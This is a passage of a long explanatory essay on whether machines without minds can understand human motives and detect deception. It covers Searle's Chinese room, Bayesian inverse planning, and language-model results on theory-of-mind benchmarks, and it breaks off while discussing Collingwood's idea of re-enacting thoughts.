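# Whether a machine without a mind can understand people's thoughts and motives, and whether only a mind can detect deception

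## The claim and the argument behind it

A man called up for military service tells a tribunal that his conscience forbids him to fight, and the tribunal has to decide whether he means it. He may be a pacifist, or he may be frightened, or he may have a business to run and no objection to war. Suppose the tribunal gives a computer program his written statement and a recording of the hearing, and asks it whether he is sincere. Many people would object, before seeing any results, that the program has no conscience and has never been afraid, so it can't know why he refuses or tell whether he is lying.

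The objection claims that a machine without a mind cannot understand people's thoughts and motives, and that only a mind can detect deception. Psychologists call the ordinary ability to work out what others think, want and feel *mindreading*, or theory of mind. Philosophers have long asked whether mindreading requires a mind. The question became practical with large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and are usually trained further to answer questions and take actions. These systems will give a fluent opinion on anyone's motives. Whether a machine should judge people, even if it could do so correctly, is a separate question.

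Leo XIV (2026) made the claim part of papal teaching in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical of 15 May on artificial intelligence. In paragraph 99 he writes that AI systems have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know "from within" what love or responsibility means. He says they can simulate empathy but do not understand anything they produce. Kravcenko disputes this paragraph in *§99 of Magnifica Humanitas and the Failure of Moral Imagination*, tracing its view of the mind to Aristotle and Aquinas and finding similar modern views in Merleau-Ponty's work on the body and Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of early AI. A person can hold a similar view without being religious. Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon, wrote in 1949 that no mechanism could feel "grief when its valves fuse". Alan Turing discussed the passage a year later, and Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) quote it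 in *Do Zombies Understand?* as an early example of tying intelligence to feeling.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning behind the objection to the tribunal's machine runs as follows.

1. Understanding a person's motives requires a mind.
2. Machines have no mind.
3. So machines cannot understand a person's motives.
4. Detecting deception requires understanding the deceiver's motives.
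5. So machines cannot detect deception.

Both conclusions follow if the premises are true and the key words keep the same meaning throughout. If "mind" means conscious feeling in step 1, it must also mean conscious feeling in step 2. Likewise, the understanding that lie detection supposedly needs in step 4 must be the same understanding that a mindless thing cannot have.

A *motive* is the consideration that moved a person to act, which may differ from the reason he gives and even from the reason he believes he had. A person *deceives* when he intentionally causes, or tries to cause, someone to believe what he thinks is false, and he *lies* when he attempts this by saying something he thinks is false. An applicant who truthfully tells the tribunal that he has gone to Quaker meetings for ten years, and hopes nobody will ask whether he goes for the company, deceives without lying. An applicant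 who has mistaken his own fear for conscience tells the tribunal something untrue, but he neither lies nor deceives, because he believes it.

These definitions help explain why step 4 sounds right. Calling a statement a lie says something about what the speaker believes and intends, not only about whether the statement is true. But the definitions don't settle what a listener needs in order to discover the speaker's beliefs and intentions.

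### What "mind" and "understanding" can mean

In step 1, "mind" can mean three things. It can mean conscious experience, so that there is something it is like to be the creature, as there presumably is for a dog and not for a stone. It can mean having thoughts that are about something, which philosophers call *intentionality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives as examples a desire for a piece of chocolate and thoughts about Manhattan or Harry Potter. It can also mean a human life, with its needs and its upbringing. Leo XIV covers all three within a few lines when he denies that machines feel joy and pain, understand their own output, or grow through relationships.

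Understanding and consciousness can exist separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who rejects the link between them could allow that a program understands language while feeling nothing, or that a robot has a dog's consciousness without understanding language. Living a human life requires more than either, since an intelligent visitor from another planet might think and feel without ever having been a child.

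Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, gives a version of the appeal to human life that needs no theology. He argues that people are special to one another because they share ways of responding: they give each other names rather than numbers, treat the dead with solemnity, know that they were born and will die, and read changes of mind in each other's faces second by second. Harcourt is defending human dignity, not a theory of mindreading, but anyone who thinks that only a fellow human could judge the objector will probably appeal to such facts.

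The meaning of "understanding a person" varies just as much. In the weakest sense, it means *prediction*, or saying correctly what the person will do, say or feel. A stronger sense is *explanation by reasons*, which means seeing what made an act seem worth doing to the person who did it. *Knowing what it is like* is a different sense, which means grasping how a state such as grief or shame feels to the person in it. Before applicants put on a uniform, a clerk with good records might predict which of them will go to prison but have no idea why they would.

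The table sets out what the first premise comes to for each pairing.

| | Mind as conscious experience | Mind as thoughts about something | Mind as a human life |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | Only a thing that feels can foresee that he will choose prison | Only a thing that can think about him and about prison can foresee it | Only someone raised among people can foresee it |
| **Explanation by reasons** | Only a thing that feels can see why refusing seemed right to him | Only a thing that can think about killing and duty can see why | Only someone who has lived with human obligations can see why |
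| **Knowing what it is like** | Only a thing that feels can grasp how his guilt would feel | Only a thing that can think about guilt can grasp how it would feel | Only someone with human needs and upbringing can grasp how it would feel |

Evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for the next. It is close to a truism that a thing without feelings cannot grasp how guilt feels. The claim that it cannot foresee what a guilty man will do is bold and empirical, and one reliable predictor with no inner life would refute it. Much of the argument's appeal seems to come from the truism, but the tribunal has to decide whether the man's statement is a lie, which may require only correct prediction of a certain kind.

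The claims about explanation by reasons are harder to place. Harcourt makes a related remark about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary robot that destroys humanity in order to make paperclips. He says such a robot would be clever but not intelligent, because it could not judge what is worth doing or for the sake of what. If he is right, one might argue that anything unable to judge what is worth doing cannot see why refusing to fight seemed worth a prison sentence. Harcourt does not take that further step, and it needs its own argument, because people often see why something seemed worth doing to a person whose values they find absurd.

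### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) presents the best-known argument that machines understand nothing. Searle directed it at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had developed to answer questions about stories. In one sample story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. People asked whether he ate the hamburger answer no without hesitation, even though the story doesn't include this, because they see why he left. Schank's programs could also answer such questions, using a stored representation of what people generally know about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

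Searle imagines doing what the computer does. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to send back. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he sends back answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and does not understand a word of the Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer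 running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

Searle agrees with his critics that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, but says he needs only clear cases. He understands English fully, French less well, German less still and Chinese not at all, and his adding machine understands nothing. In his view, the computer also has no understanding, not even the partial kind he has of German.

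The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the core of Searle's argument as a short proof. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese. Searle could run it and still not understand Chinese, so running the program is not enough. A broader version from 1984 has three premises: programs are purely formal, human minds have contents, and form alone is not enough for content. It follows that programs alone are not enough for minds.

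Searle's argument supports the premise, in the five steps above, that machines have no mind, where "mind" means thoughts that are about something. Thirty years later, Searle said the argument also showed that programs are not sufficient for consciousness, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this shift.

More importantly for the tribunal, the thought experiment assumes from the start that the machine succeeds, since the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. They would be just as good if the questions were about whether a man in a story was lying. Accepting Searle's argument about the room therefore doesn't, by itself, give a reader any reason to expect a machine to be bad at spotting liars. Searle also did not object to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

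### The functionalist reply, and understanding as performance

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, and not because of the material that plays the role. In the same way, an object is a doorstop because it holds a door open. If functionalists are right, the man in the room is only a component, and his ignorance of Chinese matters no more than a single nerve cell's. The *systems reply* attributes the understanding to the whole system of man, rulebook, symbols and scratch paper.

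Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, even outside the room, and he still would not know which Chinese word meant hamburger. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block doubt that he would be the system, and think the case would be more like two persons in one head. Cole points out that if somebody asks the room a personal question, such as what it had for breakfast, the answer in Chinese will not report Searle's breakfast or reflect his memories or tastes. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is not Searle, so his failure to understand does not show that nobody does.

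That reply blocks Searle's inference but does not show that there is a second person in the room, and he accuses his opponents of assuming that there must be one. The broader version of his argument has a more serious problem. David Chalmers, who works on consciousness, parodied it by arguing that recipes are purely formal, form alone does not suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe cannot be enough to make a cake. Running a program, like baking, is a physical process with causes and effects, and the dispute is over whether such processes can have content. Other critics would give the computer a robot body with cameras and arms, so that its symbols connect with real hamburgers. Searle answers that the camera feed would only give the man in the room more symbols to match.

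The *other minds reply* comes closest to the tribunal's situation. We can tell that other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour, so anyone who credits people with understanding on that basis should credit a machine that behaves equally well. Searle responded that the problem is what he is attributing to others when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. That is a fair point about meaning, but it gives the tribunal little help. The tribunal has only the applicant's behaviour to go on, and anyone asking the same question about the tribunal's members would have only their behaviour too.

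Some researchers go further and define understanding by performance. Goldstein and Stanovsky imagine a chatbot, Z, that only calculates, seemingly has no experience, and beats people on every language test anyone could devise. Its code and training data are open to inspection. They think whether Z understands depends on which of two definitions a person holds, and they recommend neither. A system has *functional understanding* of a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. It has *conscious understanding* if it does that and also has subjective experience.

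One objection is that Z might have memorised its answers or found a shortcut. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that a finite memory must run out, because language allows endless new sentences, and that a shortcut must fail somewhere, while Z by definition succeeds wherever people do. This reply works for Z, but real systems have passed only the tests people have given them, so they might still be relying on memory or shortcuts. People can also accept that a system performs well without saying that it understands. In *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) surveyed systems up to GPT-3, an early large language model, and concluded that rule-following and statistics could account for everything those systems did.

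The first premise needs different support under each of the two definitions. If understanding motives means performing as well as an expert, the definition doesn't require a mind, and the premise needs evidence that mindless things perform worse. If understanding motives includes conscious experience, the premise is true by definition, but it doesn't help the tribunal estimate how often the machine would be wrong. Anyone defending the argument would then have to show, at step 4, that detecting a lie takes the conscious part of understanding and not just the performance.

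### Whether present machines have minds

Philosophers and scientists dispute the second premise as well, and they dispute it differently for each sense of "mind".

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is one of the leading sceptics about machine consciousness. His paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* develops a view that ties consciousness to biology. Gardels (2026) reports one of his reasons in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, an article for the magazine Noema. Only the order of the steps matters in a computation, so it would be the same computation whether a microsecond or a million years passed between two of them, whereas time is continuous and inescapable for a living brain.

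On the other side, few claim that present systems are conscious, and more say that nobody is justified in ruling it out. Kravcenko reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the audience at the encyclical's presentation that researchers find internal states in these systems that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and added that he did not know what that meant. Kyle Fish, who studies AI welfare at the same company, put the chance that current language models are self-aware at roughly 20%. Kravcenko also finds a tension in the encyclical, because in paragraph 98 Leo XIV concedes that even the designers have a limited understanding of how their systems work. Kravcenko has a point, but ignorance of the mechanism is a reason to doubt both that the systems are conscious and that they are not. It also doesn't affect what paragraph 99 says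 about bodies and relationships.

Asking a machine whether it understands does not settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT first answered that it understood English words, then answered that it lacked genuine comprehension when it was questioned about Searle.

The case for thoughts that are about something is stronger. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the key conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of what it takes for an inner state to represent the world. One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. A separate program classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity alone, with an error rate of 1.7%. Having beliefs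 and desires takes more than representing a board, and on most theories it also requires stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that language models have beliefs and desires suggestive but inconclusive. They cite Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argued in 2025 that language models do have them. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026), speaks of "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires", which leaves open whether they are real beliefs and desires.

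Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny even that language models' words mean anything. If a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that a language model has no such intentions, so nothing determines what its sentences mean. But they also hold that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from these outputs. On that view, a program's verdict that the objector is lying might be useful even if it means nothing.

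Nobody in this debate argues that a language model has had a human life. If "mind" means that, the second premise is safe.

Specialists and the public differ on related questions, such as whether AI systems can be creative. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 people who research or build AI and 212 members of the public. Among the public, 74% strongly rejected the idea that AI systems can be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the figures describe only those who answered, not a national population.

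If we assume that machines have no mind in any of the three senses, the argument depends entirely on its first and fourth premises. To test them, we need to look at how anyone infers what a person thinks from what that person says and does.

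## Inferring thoughts from what people say and do

The tribunal that hears the objector cannot observe his thoughts directly, so its members infer his beliefs or desires from what he has said and done. They draw on what nearly everyone knows about people: they act on their beliefs to get what they want, and someone who thinks killing is wrong usually avoids work that helps others kill. According to the *theory account* of mindreading, people constantly make such inferences by applying general knowledge of how beliefs, desires and actions connect, as a mechanic uses knowledge of engines to diagnose a rattle.

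The word "theory" in "theory of mind" goes back to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have one. Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024) explain in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* that Premack and Woodruff thought the word fitted because nobody can observe a mental state directly, so anyone who makes predictions about one needs a model that rests on assumptions about how minds work. In one version of this account, children build the model much as scientists would, by trying out explanations on the people around them. In the main rival, the simulation account, people use their own thinking as a model of the other person's.

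### From behaviour to belief

Suppose the tribunal learns that the applicant turned down a well-paid job in a munitions factory two years before his call-up. From general knowledge, the members can think of possible reasons, such as distance, danger or an objection to making weapons. He then took a job in a quarry that paid less, was further from home and was just as dangerous. Distance and danger now look like poor explanations, and the members conclude that he believed making weapons was wrong. From that belief they can predict, for instance, that he would refuse a desk job at an ordnance depot. If he accepts the desk job, they have to reconsider their conclusion.

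A person can reason this way without ever having refused anything or knowing how refusing feels, so the procedure seems to need no conscious experience. Somebody had to live among people to learn what they do for money and what they do on principle, but the person who applies that knowledge may have learned it by reading, as historians learn about long-gone royal courts. A language model's training text contains a great deal of this knowledge.

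The procedure may still need a mind in the sense of having thoughts that are about something. Concluding that a man believes weapons are wrong seems to involve thinking about him and about weapons. Searle would deny that a computer does this, but as with his Chinese room, the computer would produce the same conclusion whether or not he is right.

The thing being observed doesn't need a mind either. Gurney and colleagues describe an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people watched geometric shapes move in and out of a rectangle and bump into each other. The viewers interpreted these movements as social behaviour.

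### The same inference with numbers

Researchers who build mindreading programs have given the theory account a mathematical form, *Bayesian inverse planning*. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), a study of animated characters, explains the name: planning starts from a goal and produces a plan, and inverse planning starts from a plan and infers the goal. The rule is

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

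P(goal) is the *prior*, meaning how likely the goal was before anyone saw the person act. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, meaning how probable these actions would be if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers for each possible goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so the results add up to 100%.

For example, a woman might give money to a hospital either because she wants praise or because she wants to help. An observer initially thinks the two motives are equally likely, and he knows that people who want praise give publicly 90% of the time, while people who want to help do so 50% of the time. If she gives publicly, he can multiply the initial probability of each motive by the probability that someone with that motive gives publicly. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for praise and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25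 for helping, so the probability that she wants praise is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 64%.

Later the observer learns that she also made an anonymous gift. A praise-seeker does that 10% of the time and a helper 50%. The products become 0.045 and 0.125, and the probability that she wants praise falls to about 26%. The anonymous gift outweighs the public one because praise-seekers rarely give anonymously, whereas helpers often give publicly. The calculation assumes that, given her motive, knowing about one gift doesn't help predict the other. That would be false if she had planned for the anonymous gift to leak.

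### Where the numbers come from

A charity could count how many of its donors give publicly, but to get the likelihoods it would first have to sort them by motive, which is what it is trying to find out. Researchers therefore usually derive the likelihoods from an assumption about people. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) points out that any behaviour has an infinite number of possible explanations, and that inference is possible because we assume people act rationally, choosing what best serves their goals given what they believe.

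*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a program that applies this assumption to situations described in words. To set its prior, the program works out the shortest plan for reaching each goal and treats goals with shorter plans as more likely. For its likelihood, it assumes that the probability of an action rises with exp(β × value), where the value is higher for actions that reach the goal sooner. If β is zero, the imagined person acts at random, and if β is very large, he almost always takes the best action. This rule allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, which is a serious limit when the person is frightened, proud or drunk. Likelihoods could also come from a model trained to reproduce human choices.

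The method also works only with the motives on its list. Suppose the donor really gives to reduce her tax bill and doesn't care who knows, so she gives publicly half of the time, just as a helper would. After the two gifts, an observer who has listed only praise and helping will put the probability that she wants to help at 74%. He won't notice his mistake, because her gifts are what he would expect from a helper. If he had listed all three motives as equally likely, he would have ended with about 15% for praise and 42% each for helping and tax. He would then have known that he was uncertain, but acts that fit two motives equally well could never show him which one she had.

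*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) argues that Bayesian accounts generally take candidate models of another mind as an input, although how an observer comes up with those models is what most needs explaining. *AutoToM* (2025) partly addresses this with a program that proposes its own model of the person, runs the inference and then adjusts the model. The program still cannot test a motive that it never proposes.

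### How language models do on the tests

Language models need no list or formula from their users. Researchers test them with the stories that psychologists use on children and adults.

The best-known test of inferring people's thoughts is the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child being tested has to say where Sally will look when she returns. Psychologists use a false belief because a child who simply reports where the marble is will get the answer wrong. Other tests concern speech that people don't mean literally. *CogToM* (2026), a collection of such tests, includes irony, white lies and *faux pas*, in which the reader has to notice that someone has said the wrong thing.

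The early results now matter mainly as history. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children. The tasks used forty stories that Michal Kosinski's research assistant wrote so that the model could not have memorised them. Another team found that GPT-4 matched adults on false belief and beat them on irony. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-4 was about ten points below the human score of 85.4% on ToMBench, a set of tests that includes faux pas.

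Newer models pass almost all of the classic tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four reasoning models, which are trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer: GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. All four solved the Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini made any mistakes on the harder version about what one character thinks another believes. GPT-5 also answered and explained everything correctly on seven stories about lies, white lies, jokes, sarcasm and the like. In 2023, most models did worse on such tests than children aged seven to ten.

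The few mistakes were reasonable. In one story, a boy cleaning the kitchen opens a cabinet and a bag of flour bursts all over the room. His father walks in and remarks on how clean everything is. Claude considered sarcasm but decided that the father had seen only the clean part.

Longer conversations are harder. FANToM tests this with small talk among several people, some of whom leave, miss something and come back. The reader has to say what each person believes, who could answer a given question and who has heard a given fact. The strictest score counts a scenario only if every answer about it is right. In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.3 on it. In a rerun with 2026 models, posted on the forum LessWrong as *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60.

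The graduate students who took the original test scored 87.5, but the comparison is rough because the rerun used a fifth of the scenarios and a language model as the marker. Some of the official answers are also doubtful. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina as Elena, who had been there earlier. GPT-5.5 or another model inferred that Collin would expect Nina to know what Elena had heard, and the marker counted this sensible answer as wrong. The models also made real errors, such as assuming that a man who joined late knew a story the group had heard before he arrived.

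### Knowing what someone believes and using it

After ascribing a belief to the man, a tribunal predicts what he would do and judges what he did. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) designed *SimpleToM* to test these steps separately, and later tested newer models. It has 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%.

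| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score far below 50% means that the model repeatedly makes the same mistake. GPT-4o answers that Mary cannot know about the mould, but then faults her for buying the chips, as if she knew what the reader knows. The wording of the question doesn't seem to be the cause, since three strong models stayed below 30% on judgement through several rewordings. People who answered questions on 50 of the stories were much more consistent. But the comparison favours people, because Gu and colleagues kept only the stories that three human annotators all found valid, fewer than a third of those they generated.

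Models do much better when the prompt repeats their own answer about what the character knew. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. GPT-4o scored only 42.2% on judging behaviour with the same reminder.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) studied the gap in three small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the character knew 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour only 28.9% of the time, and a reminder raised that to 63.2%. When Gu and colleagues ran the test, the same model scored 88.1% and 38.5%, so the scores depend a good deal on how researchers run it. Saxena and colleagues also found that worked examples could raise Llama's score on behaviour while lowering its score on judgement. They leave open whether the models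 lack some ability or have it but don't use it.

The effect of reminders suggests that failure to use it explains at least part of the gap. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that mindreading involves deciding whether, and how deeply, to think about someone's mental states, and then drawing the right inference. They argue that researchers have focused too much on the second step. Gurney and colleagues similarly distinguish prompted from spontaneous mindreading. A shopper waiting in line may guess, unprompted, that the items in front of her are a treat for a promotion. A model that works out Mary's ignorance only when a question points to it would be little help to a tribunal, because nobody would know which questions to ask.

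In games, the best models act on what they infer about an opponent. For *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models each play one of two repeated games. In one, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer adapts to the player's choices, so a good player has to anticipate how their moves will change what the employer expects. GPT-5 earned about as much as the people did. Most of the other models earned less, though asking them to predict the employer's move before choosing improved their results. The other game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 beat the human average at every level, and as the opponents became more sophisticated, its results improved while people's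 got slightly worse.

The people in this study believed they were playing against another person, but every opponent was a simple algorithm. Both they and GPT-5 succeeded by treating the algorithm as something with expectations. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can infer a hidden strategy from behaviour and exploit it. It also shows how well such inference can work when the opponent has no mind.

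Models have had more trouble when mental states change, as they would in someone whose fear of battle slowly turned into a principle. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes DynToM, a test with 78,100 questions about people whose beliefs, feelings and intentions shift from scene to scene. The models tested scored on average 44.7% below people.

### Whether the models exploit surface patterns

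Critics say that models pass such tests by recognising familiar stories. The psychologist Tomer Ullman supported this claim in 2023 by changing the stories slightly. In the original, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and someone who hasn't looked inside believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, or had the person fill it herself, so that she would no longer be fooled. GPT-3.5, which passed the original, often answered as though nothing had changed. In later experiments, a computer searched for stories that the models would get wrong, and GPT-4o's accuracy on these fell to 9%.

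In *Silico-centric Theory of Mind*, Mukherjee and Chang (2024) showed that GPT-4-Turbo got nearly everything right on stories about double bluffs and white lies. They then asked it whether an exact copy of itself would need extra instructions for the same test. In all 250 trials, it wrote long instructions that the copy did not need. They conclude that the model had no grasp of what its copy knew, but a habit of giving long, helpful answers might explain the result just as well.

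In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) expect a theory of mind to be an actual theory. An observer should use the same set of beliefs about people to predict acts from motives and to infer motives from acts. For example, an observer who thinks that people seeking praise give publicly more often than people who want to help has to consider praise a more likely motive after seeing a public gift. These predictions and inferences should also carry over from one setting to another, such as from hospitals to museums.

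To test this, they gave GPT-4o every version of a small puzzle. A character stands beside a closed box, with a basket fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and the character has beliefs about the contents and likes or dislikes each fruit. A second puzzle has the same logic but uses two festival films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. In both puzzles, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model of human reasoning that uses beliefs, desires and the effort or waiting time each choice requires. But its predictions in the two puzzles had a correlation of only 0.48, and its inferences about desires had a correlation of only 0.18. Its inferences from characters' actions were also inconsistent with its own predictions of how characters would act.

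This is better evidence against a theory than a failure on one odd story, because it requires the model only to be consistent, not to think as people do. But it concerns a single model, GPT-4o, from May 2024. Muchovej and colleagues compared it with an ideal reasoner and not with people, whose inferences about desires may not be perfectly consistent either.

Part of the criticism no longer applies to newer models. de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, so that the models could not have seen them in training. The models passed most of them but still failed on two types. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is on top of the suitcase, not inside it, so Adu will see it when he comes back. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and said that Adu would look on the chest.

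That looks exactly like the habit the critics describe, but a reasoner could understand beliefs well and still misjudge what a person can see in a room. Adults sometimes fail altered stories too. De Haan and colleagues attribute the improvement since 2023 to models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally do no better on these tests than models without the extra training, and that some got worse when they reasoned for longer.

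### What happens inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it gets its answers. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, mainly with Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. The model has to predict where Alice will go to find it. In a parallel story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it, and the model has to identify where the photograph shows the truck. A third version replaces the story with a few lines of computer code in which one variable either keeps a copy of an old value or changes along with the original.

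They examined the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran the model on two prompts that differed in one respect, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. One group of heads in the middle layers detects whether a representation is out of date, and another group in later layers retrieves the answer.

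The model uses largely the same heads for Alice's belief, the photograph and the code. Sahin and colleagues also measured how an outdated photograph changes the middle group's activity, then added that change while the model read about Alice. This moved the answer from one street to the other slightly more strongly than the change they measured with stories about beliefs did.

These results count against simple memorisation, because a model that had only learned the plot of the Sally-Anne story would not need the same machinery for computer code. They also fit the finding by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues that models track which character saw which change. But the results don't show that the model treats a belief as anything more than a record that may be out of date. In people, one region of the brain responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues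 found no such specialised part in the model, though they note that one may still exist and that their stories were simple and regular.

If a system can pass this test by comparing a stored value with a current one, it can pass without knowing that beliefs belong to people who want things. It is therefore correct to say that the models "only" track information when they solve this task, but that doesn't mean they must be bad at it.

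### What this route delivers

A system can predict people's thoughts and actions by reasoning from their behaviour and general knowledge, without having feelings or an upbringing. The models' failures give little support to the idea that this takes a mind. GPT-4o correctly identified that Mary could not see the mould but condemned her anyway. A short reminder in the prompt removed most of that error in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which should not have happened if the error came from a lack of consciousness.

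This method also gives a thin sort of explanation by reasons. "She gave publicly because she wanted praise" names the consideration that moved her, and an observer can reach that conclusion using only the formula. But in the formula, praise is only a label that links some acts with others. The formula could also lead to the conclusion that a woman gives money away to be near the colour blue, and nothing in it would show that this motive, unlike a wish for praise, leaves her conduct as puzzling as before. A human observer notices the difference at once, perhaps because he can imagine wanting praise himself. The formula also can't show what it is like to want praise, since it would give the same numbers if nobody had ever felt anything.

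## Understanding someone by thinking their thoughts again

A member of the tribunal who has no objection to war can still try to reason as the applicant does. She supposes that killing is wrong whatever the cause, and asks what follows about driving an ambulance at the front. The driver kills nobody, but some of the men he saves will go back to the trenches, and his driving frees another man to fight. She concludes that someone who held the belief strictly might also refuse to drive an ambulance, and she expects the applicant to say so. She uses a little general knowledge about how beliefs lead to action, but most of her thinking is about ambulances, armies and killing.

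According to the simulation account, people understand one another largely by thinking each other's thoughts again. This account is the best philosophical support for the claim that a machine without a mind cannot understand people's thoughts. If following a man's reasoning means going through it oneself, then anything that cannot think about killing cannot follow a pacifist's reasoning.

### Re-enacting the past

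The philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood argued in *The Idea of History* (1946) that historians understand the dead by rethinking their thoughts. A historian cannot observe the past, and his job is to criticise what witnesses report, not simply believe it. He has to discover from documents and other remains what their makers thought. To understand an emperor's edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman laws, he has to do more than translate the words. He has to see the situation as the emperor saw it, work out the possible responses and the reasons for each, and so go through the process that led the emperor to his decision.

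The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* gives an example of what this adds to prediction. An observer who noticed that crowds in Rome cheer whenever white smoke rises from the Sistine Chapel could predict the next cheer without knowing why they cheer. To explain it, he has to know that the crowd takes the smoke as a sign that there is a new pope. Collingwood thinks historians always want this kind of answer, an explanation by reasons. When they ask why Brutus stabbed Caesar, they want to know what Brutus thought that made him decide to do it.

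A person can rethink a thought without agreeing with it. If a traveller dreads a mountain pass because he believes devils live there, a historian who objects that there are no devils has not begun to understand the journey. Collingwood says that he can follow one of Plato's arguments while knowing how to refute it, and that without both abilities he would lose either Plato's thought or his own. In the same way, a tribunal member can follow the applicant's reasoning to its conclusion and keep her own opinion of the war.

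Collingwood also made the much stranger claim that someone who rethinks Euclid's thought performs the same act of thinking, not just a similar one. Suppose a man thinks for five seconds that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal, gets distracted for three seconds, and returns to the thought. Collingwood counts this as one act, interrupted and resumed. If a gap of three seconds makes no difference, he sees no reason why a gap of centuries should, or a change of thinker from Euclid to Collingwood. He says he and Euclid differ from two typewriters, which can only perform similar acts, because "a mind is not a machine with various functions".

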